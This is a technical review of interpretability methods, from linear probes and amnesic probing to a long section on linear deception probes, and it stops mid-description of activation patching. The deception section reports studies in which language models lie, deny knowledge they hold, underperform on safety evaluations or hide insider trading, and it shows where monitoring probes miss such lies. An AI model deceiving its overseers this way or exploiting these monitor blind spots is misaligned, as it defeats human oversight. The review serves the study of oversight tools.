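A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations, such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or the latitude of a city. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations carry information about the concept, but the network doesn't necessarily represent the concept or rely on it.

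### Fitting a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation vector h at one layer, and fits a model that predicts the label from h. The network's own weights stay fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe for part-of-speech tags as

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A has one row per tag, and each row is a direction in activation space. A tag's score is the dot product of h with its direction, plus a constant from b. Training chooses A and b to minimise the cross-entropy,

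−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

which is large when the probe gives the correct tags a low probability. If the concept is a number, such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = w·h + b, usually with a penalty on large weights.

A linear probe is fit to labels from annotators or a database, not to the network's output, so it can be perfectly accurate even if the later layers use none of the information it decodes.

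### The linear representation hypothesis

In some early language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a fixed offset encoded gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this observation. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If this is true, a dot product is the natural way to read a concept, and the direction a probe finds may be one of the network's own variables rather than just a useful predictor.

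Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They complain that most of these papers assume the hypothesis without saying what would refute it. One counterexample would refute the strong version, that networks represent all features linearly, but none can refute the weak version, that they represent some features linearly, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

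Lee and colleagues propose to fix a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset before making the claim. The feature is then linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

E[ ℓ(Wh + b, y) ] ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the error measure and ε a tolerance chosen in advance. The smallest value the left side can take is the misfit of the class of linear readouts. The dataset matters a great deal. On one test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to…", a set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75%, and on a larger test it scored below 30%.

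A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when they were "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. This can happen for the same reason as in the earlier example of a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A stone is black if exactly one of two things is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or White is about to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have reported that the network stores the board non-linearly.

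### Decoded, represented, used

Beating a sensible baseline on new data is enough to show that a probe can decode a concept. The baseline needs to be chosen carefully because simple guessing can score well. In one test on BERT, a 2018 language model, a linear probe labelled named entities with 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

Saying that the network represents the concept is a claim about what the network learned in training. A word's embedding identifies the word, so a flexible probe with enough examples could decode anything that depends only on the word, including its Scrabble score, but few people would conclude that the network represents Scrabble scores. Supporting the claim requires comparing the network with networks without that training, checking how much the probe could have memorised, and giving some reason to prefer this concept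 to others that correlate with it.

To say that a network uses a representation is to make a causal claim. Lee and colleagues say that a network uses a representation if editing it produces the corresponding change in the output. If a direction represents "plural", pushing the activation along it should turn "is" into "are". The difference between decoding and use matters most when someone wants to monitor a model for deception with a probe, since the probe could be detecting a topic or tone that usually accompanies lying.

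### A concept that a line cannot read

A network can also use a concept that a linear probe misses entirely. Suppose a layer has two activations and stores a yes-or-no concept as distance from the origin. Inputs with label 0 land on (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and inputs with label 1 land on (±2, 0) and (0, ±2).

The four points of each label average to (0, 0), so neither activation correlates with the label. The least-squares fit therefore has zero weights and predicts ½ everywhere. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the same result. At zero weights and a predicted probability of ½, the slope of the loss is the sum of (½ − label)·h over the eight points, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights do better. A probe on the squared length s = h₁² + h₂² predicts every label correctly, since s is 1 for label 0 and 4 for label 1, so (s − 1)/3 equals the label.

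A later layer could easily decode the label from this code. An MLP with four hidden units can compute |h₁| + |h₂|, which is 1 for label 0 and 2 for label 1. The zero weights are therefore as misleading as the flat line fitted to y = x².

The result also depends on the error measure and the inputs. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 separates two of the label-1 points from the other six points, so a researcher who searched for the most accurate line could report 75% accuracy, even though the best fit by either loss is a constant. If the dataset contained only the inputs at (1, 0) and (2, 0), the linear probe h₁ − 1 would be perfect.

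Language models don't seem to store the most commonly probed concepts in the length of the activation vector. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on activations rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes on the raw activations, and probes given only the length stayed near chance. This is good evidence about the length of the whole vector, but it would not reveal a concept stored as distance within a few of its thousands of dimensions, because that distance would hardly change the total length.

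An activation's length still affects what the model does. Aparin and Gaintseva pushed activations strongly towards a concept and then made them 20% longer without changing their direction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the concept stayed nearly the same. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that disturbing the direction of activations damages partly different functions than disturbing their length in Pythia, a family of small open models, and notes that the usual hypothesis does not cover length.

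### Onion representations

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that trained networks can encode information in magnitude. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, updating a single vector called the state. Csordás and colleagues trained one type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The states had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size solved the task at least 95% of the time.

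They first expected a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, and in the largest networks they found one. The smallest networks added all the symbols into the same space at shrinking scales. If each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the sequence a, b, c becomes

h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c,

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The scales after the first add up to less than 0.67, so a dominates and the network outputs it. The network then subtracts a, which leaves b as the largest term, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the layers in order. It saves room. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would take 270 directions, and the scaled code needs only 30.

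On networks with 64 numbers in the state, a linear probe had an accuracy of 1% and an MLP probe 4%, so this code is harder to read than the squared length, where one hidden layer was enough. A probe that read one symbol, subtracted it and read the next reached 97%. The network itself repeated the sequences correctly 97% of the time, so the low accuracy of the linear and MLP probes is due almost entirely to the probes rather than the network.

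Interventions on the small networks gave the same result. Swapping linear subspaces between two inputs never produced the intended sequence when the hidden state had 64 numbers, but adding the scaled difference between a new symbol and the old one worked 87% of the time. Csordás and colleagues also showed that the search for subspaces can succeed on networks this small. In networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output as input, the search found a linear code for pairs of neighbouring symbols, with an accuracy of 95%.

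Testing only the onion intervention on the large networks would have led to the opposite mistake, because the wrong description would have received a high score. With 1,024 numbers in the state, swapping linear subspaces worked 100% of the time, and the onion intervention worked 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues think the onion intervention succeeds there because the large networks also fill their state in a regular order, which the scaling can imitate.

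Onion representations refute the strong linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general. Their relevance to language models is less certain because their elements can be accessed only in sequence, they appeared only in small networks, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers.

### Evidence from language models

Lee and colleagues list many features that language models have been found to represent linearly, including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. Their counterexamples include days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate many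 features well over a useful range.

How damaging the counterexamples are depends on what counts as linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causally active variable non-linearly, even though it cited work on features that need several dimensions. On this view, a circular feature is still linear if linear maps can pick out the plane it lies in. Someone who requires one direction per concept would count the same feature as a refutation.

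Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied when linear codes appear. They found a single linear map from the model's representation of the subject to that of the answer for facts such as a country's capital, but not for facts such as a company's chief executive. This difference correlated with how often the two names occurred together in the training text. A linear probe that works for famous cases may therefore do badly on obscure ones, which would be easy to miss with a dataset of famous cases.

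The proofs that training favours linear codes apply to the last layer, where a linear map produces the logits, but probes and interventions usually work best in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues treat this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, those proofs do not justify a probe on a middle layer.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between building an activation as a sum of feature directions and recovering each feature from that sum with a dot product, both of which are called "linear". A linear probe tests only whether a feature can be recovered. The paper proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can achieve. The onion representation is an extreme case, since its state is a weighted sum of symbol vectors but a linear probe can hardly read it.

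### Probing networks with random weights

If a probe does equally well on a network that has learned nothing, its accuracy is poor evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score T. They then build B null models by randomising weights, train a new probe on each, and compute

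p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing all twelve layers of the standard BERT model with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

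The paper first tested sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences from IMDb. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe predicted sentiment from the average of the token activations. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with all their weights randomised, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

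The probe could decode sentiment from random networks because a random embedding still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors is a scrambled word count, and the probe can learn from the labels that "excellent" indicates positive sentiment. The probe's accuracy on BERT therefore doesn't support the claim that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. BERT may still have such a representation, since averaging over tokens may have blurred it, and two networks can have equally accurate probes while only one of them organises its activations around sentiment.

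The same comparison for part-of-speech tags, on 500 sentences, gave a more positive result. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only ones that did significantly better than the random networks. The gains over the random networks were much smaller than the gains over always guessing the most common tag. Much of the information again comes with the word itself, but the middle layers add to it, as one would expect if they use context to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb.

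The third test concerned geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had reported that linear probes can recover the coordinates of places from language models, which some people took as a sign that the models contain a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated part of this work on Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

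From the embeddings alone, the probe explained almost half the variation in coordinates (R² of about 0.45). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. That figure is so large partly because the random networks' scores differ little from one another. It shows that the improvement is reliable but doesn't measure its size.

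This null model deliberately keeps the trained embeddings, so it tests only what the later layers contribute and can't show that the 0.45 is an artefact. A null model with random embeddings would test whether training produced any of the geography. Neither would show that Pythia uses the coordinates when it answers a question about distance.

### Linear or flexible probes

The main argument for linear probes is that the network's own components begin by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so information that a linear map can extract is directly available to the next component. A linear probe also has little capacity to compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Its success would then provide no evidence of what the network had computed.

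Networks are non-linear, so a flexible probe can find information that a linear probe misses, as it did with the distance code. But removing all limits on flexibility doesn't help. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any network matches any algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily flexible. They also found perfect matches for language models with random weights.

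Hewitt and Liang suggested using a control task to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. The task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as a number. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

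| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe is clearly better for this task, because the large MLP was only a tenth of a point more accurate and could memorise nearly everything. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have done better only because a probe can identify individual words from it more easily.

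The result was less clear for grammatical links, where the probe had to find the word each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3, over three points more than the simplest probe, but it scored 93.0 on the control task. The extra accuracy could come from non-linear structure in ELMo or from memorisation by the probe, and we cannot tell which from these numbers alone.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random tags comes entirely from the probe, since the network cannot have encoded those tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the tags depend on the word, which the activations do encode. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart will therefore raise the control accuracy of any probe. The paper's own method, which trains a prompt so that the model itself outputs the tag, scored 74.5% on the control task. That score would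 have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests ranked it as the most selective. Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the representation, so researchers should be careful when they use it to compare representations.

Random labels can also be adapted to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls, and the average margin was too large for position to explain. It was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26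 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

Another approach puts a price on the data a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, asks how many bits it would take to send someone the labels if they already had the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The probe predicts each label after training only on the earlier ones, and the cost is the sum

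Σ −log₂ p(yₜ | hₜ, θₜ₋₁),

where θₜ₋₁ are the probe's weights before it receives label t. With 45 equally likely tags, a probe that knows nothing pays about 5.5 bits per word. A probe that finds a simple regularity soon pays very little, while one that has to memorise goes on paying for every new word. Two probes with the same final accuracy can thus have very different totals.

Description length lets researchers compare linear and flexible probes on one scale without ruling out either. A flexible probe gets a shorter description length only if it learns the pattern from few examples. On the distance code, a probe with a squared term would soon need almost no bits per label, while a linear probe would continue to need about one. But a short description length shows only that the concept is easy to extract, not whether the network extracts it.

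### Removing what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a concept by removing it from the representation. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which had been about 94% before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

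| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

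The probes predicted phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information from BERT's activations did no harm. Removing coarse part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance (p = 0.871), although six is a small sample for such a test. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this is weak because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage as removing those relations.

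These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions. So the claim that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds when the word is visible, but looks doubtful when it is hidden.

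The method removes only what linear probes can find. Applied to the distance code, it would stop at the first step because no linear fit improves on a constant, and the network would go on using the concept. Redundant copies of a concept can also hide the network's use of it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied amnesic probing to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy hardly changed even when the procedure was used to remove the label they had to predict. The paper's tentative explanation is that the procedure removed too little and that other dimensions held further copies of the information. A drop in performance much larger than the random control's is therefore good evidence that a network uses something in the deleted directions, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

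## Probes for deception as a test of the linear surrogate

A deception probe is a linear probe trained to separate a language model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. It reduces the activations for an answer to one weighted sum, so anyone who relies on it assumes that a single direction can represent deception, whatever the lie is about. A deception probe is a much harder test of the linear surrogate than a part-of-speech probe, because it has to work on lies that nobody has collected yet, while a part-of-speech probe only has to work on sentences like those in its training data.

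### Training and scoring

The most common training method uses contrasting instructions. A researcher writes two system prompts, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. One instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. After each prompt, the researcher inserts the same statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as if the model had written it, and trains a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt came before. Researchers usually leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. Because the words are identical, the probe can only learn what the instruction changes in the activations. Researchers hope that the same change occurs when a model deceives without being instructed to.

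Other probes learn from labelled answers. To label an answer as a lie, researchers need to know what the model would say if it were not lying. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, treats a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

Most papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a probe to flag lies requires one. Researchers often set the threshold so that 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests exceed it, and then count how many lies exceed it too.

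A probe can do well on one of the two measures and fail completely on the other. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's replies about hazardous knowledge. In most of the lies, the model denied knowing an answer it had been able to give elsewhere. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies. This can happen if, for example, honest replies score around 1 and lies around 2, while 1% of ordinary answers score above 3.

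Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the replies with 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% of those directions reached about 0.926 or more. Nearly all the lies were denials and few of the honest replies were, so any direction that happens to respond to the wording of a denial separates the lies from the honest replies well. Checking only whether each reply contains a denial, without using activations, gives 0.916.

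### Results on new kinds of lies

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained a probe on simple facts with contrasting instructions, then tested it on richer scenarios, including one where a model acting as a trading bot trades on inside information and then has to report to its boss, and another where a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), reports that the probe's AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96, but that it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. On role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.964.

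Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected it, the probe flagged 73.2%.

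Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tried the method on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It detected prompted lies better in more capable models. They also fine-tuned two models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. To test whether fine-tuning was responsible, they gave the original models the gender secret in a prompt. The probe was still close to chance, so the kind of lie seems to have been a problem even without fine-tuning.

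A single overall score can hide such a gap. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, tested on both prompted and spontaneous deception. The detector separated truthful answers from prompted deception almost perfectly, but barely from spontaneous deception.

Failures like these have at least three possible explanations. The model may not represent deception linearly, the word "deception" may cover several concepts, or the probe may have learned to detect something else from its training set.

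### Whether a linear probe is enough

If the problem were a lack of linear structure, a linear probe would do badly even when trained on the kind of lie it has to detect. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained with the standard contrasting instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets and scored 0.374 on one of them. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

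Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and they tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The non-linear probe could also use products of pairs of activations. These are the AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

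| What the model does in the lie | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Linear probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe generalised no better overall, while a linear probe trained on the right examples did well on three of the four. That linear probe also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The 0.82 figure may partly reflect bad labels, since Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in this type of test.

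These results show that a linear probe can be enough within one dataset, but not that the same direction is enough for all of them. For example, the best linear fit to y = x² has slope 1 on [0, 1] and slope −1 on [−1, 0]. Each line fits its own interval well but ranks the points in the other interval in exactly the wrong order. The AUROC of 0.13 in the table could be such a reversal, although a misleading cue in the training data would also produce it.

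Training a probe on several datasets is a better test for a shared direction than training it on one. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one dataset at a time, the average AUROC was 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the five others. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average on unseen datasets to 0.850, or 0.915 if the replies about hazardous knowledge are left out. One direction can therefore cover more kinds of lie than the single-dataset results suggest.

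### One concept or several

If "deception" covers several concepts, a probe trained for one type should detect that type better than a general probe does. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair. They also used a small validation set to choose the best general-purpose probe, which raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets by only 0.032, to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

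The second gain is an upper bound, because they picked each winning probe after seeing its results on the same data. Two checks suggest that the gain isn't all luck. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one type of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three expected by chance. But six of the 16 probes, those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, had such strongly correlated scores that they seem to detect much the same thing.

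Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No type was best throughout. For example, at an early layer, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting false claims about the model itself, while training on omissions worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on all three together was never best. This is consistent with deception being several concepts, but the comparison covers one model and includes no significance tests.

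*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied the repeated removal of amnesic probing to deceptive arguments and found about 20 directions that encode deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models. These numbers depend partly on the procedure, so they should not be read as counts of concepts. For any yes-or-no label, removing the single direction that joins the average activations of the two classes makes the averages equal, and the best linear fit is then a constant. Repeated probing takes more steps because each probe finds a somewhat different direction.

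### What the training set taught

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training data is at fault by keeping the linear probe and changing the examples. They gave models personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted the false answers as lies because the same models answer correctly as ordinary assistants.

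In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed the persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona. In the second test, both kinds of answer followed the persona's prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when the instruction asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong answer was "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

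| Training data | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting instructions (method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two probes differ mainly in the added training questions, where telling the truth means disobeying. These questions target the problem tested in the last column, so the perfect score there is unsurprising. The improvement on personas is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Still, the list of misleading cues is probably incomplete. On Gemma 4, another probe was almost perfect on all three of the paper's tests for such cues, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The repaired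 probe also detects only statements that contradict facts the model has learned, and people can deceive without making such statements.

The formatting test matters for another result from Natarajan and colleagues. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens, and the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%, although they compared only three layers. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, but the probes may partly detect whether an answer fits its instructions. In one of their examples, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

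A probe can also learn from the setting and ignore the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes trained on contrasting instructions. All but one scored above 0.95 on a test where honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. On role-playing scenarios, where the answer itself determines whether an example is deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706. The paper also suggests that its smaller model could explain why this score is far below the 0.964 reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

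Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these denials, 78 were false and 112 were honest. Their probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, compared with 0.733 for the top 2.5% of random directions. The false and honest denials answered different questions, so the remaining signal could still come from the topic.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined the failure by analyzing activations. They trained a probe on role-playing lies by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on reports about insider trading (AUROC 0.706) and deliberate underperformance (0.606). They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred well. With about 15 of the top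 100 components, a probe fitted only to the role-playing data reached 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. The training data therefore contained a useful direction, but the original probe relied on others.

That search used labelled lies from the new datasets, which nobody would have for an unknown kind of deception. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge whether it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the one found by the search for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance. The best components also varied between datasets, so the result doesn't show that one direction works for all of them.

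Misleading training data is the best-supported of the three explanations, because changing the examples fixed a linear probe. The evidence that deception is several concepts is harder to interpret. A probe matched to one type of deception may do better because that type is a distinct concept, or because the probe's training prompt shares more cues with the test. To tell these apart, researchers would need to remove the known cues from every type of deception and then compare one pooled probe with a set of specialised ones, and none of these studies does both.

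### Whether the labels are right

All three explanations assume that the test labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't be sure they are. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and they find that many test cases have simpler explanations. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to cause a false belief. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, its reply included stage directions, as if it were writing fiction, so a probe that doesn't flag such a reply may be correct.

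Smith and colleagues also doubt that all kinds of deception must share an internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them. It may find each one through a separate search. The researchers don't expect language models to work exactly this way, but if deception were a similar pattern, neither a linear nor a non-linear probe would have a shared signal to learn.

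Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by keeping only cases where the fine-tuned model's written reasoning mentioned the secret that its answer denied. This helps, but it restricts the test to lies that researchers can already detect another way.

### What an alarm or a silent probe supports

Suppose that a probe flags 73% of lies and 1% of honest answers, and that one answer in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. A flag therefore raises the probability that an answer is a lie from 0.1% to about 7%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If the probe doesn't flag an answer, the probability falls to about 0.03%.

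Those figures apply only to lies like the ones used to measure the 73%. A probe flagged none of the 139 false denials of hazardous knowledge, so a low score on that kind of answer is no evidence of honesty. A high score shows only that an answer's activations resemble those of the deceptive training examples, and the resemblance may come from role-play or from disobeying an instruction.

Defenders of probes can accept all this and still find them useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several. They consider the strong hope far out of reach and the weak one plausible. A detector may fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. It also adds little computation, since it needs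 only one dot product per answer on activations that the model has already computed. In the example above, reviewers would read 1,072 answers instead of 100,000 and still find 73 of the 100 lies.

The probe tends to miss lies of the same kind together, as it did with the 139 denials, so repeated lies can still go undetected. If it missed each lie independently with a probability of 27%, it would miss all of five lies only about 0.14% of the time. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide which deception worries them most, train a probe for it and test the probe on matching scenarios.

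This advice is sound where such scenarios exist, but missed lies are harder to measure than false alarms. Developers have plenty of ordinary answers for measuring false alarms, and can plan how many they can review. To measure missed lies, they need confirmed examples of the deception that concerns them, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have these for strategic deception.

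## Activation patching and the assumption of separate effects

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its activation on another input and measures the change in the output. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a large change is direct evidence that the output depends on the component. Researchers often also treat the change as the component's own contribution to the behaviour. This assumes a surrogate model in which each component has a separate effect and the effects add up.

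### A patching run

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model recall that the Colosseum is in Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual steps:

1. Choose two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt), and an output score, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
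2. Run the model on one prompt and save the activation of the chosen component.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the score with its value in the same run without the patch.
5. Repeat for the other components.

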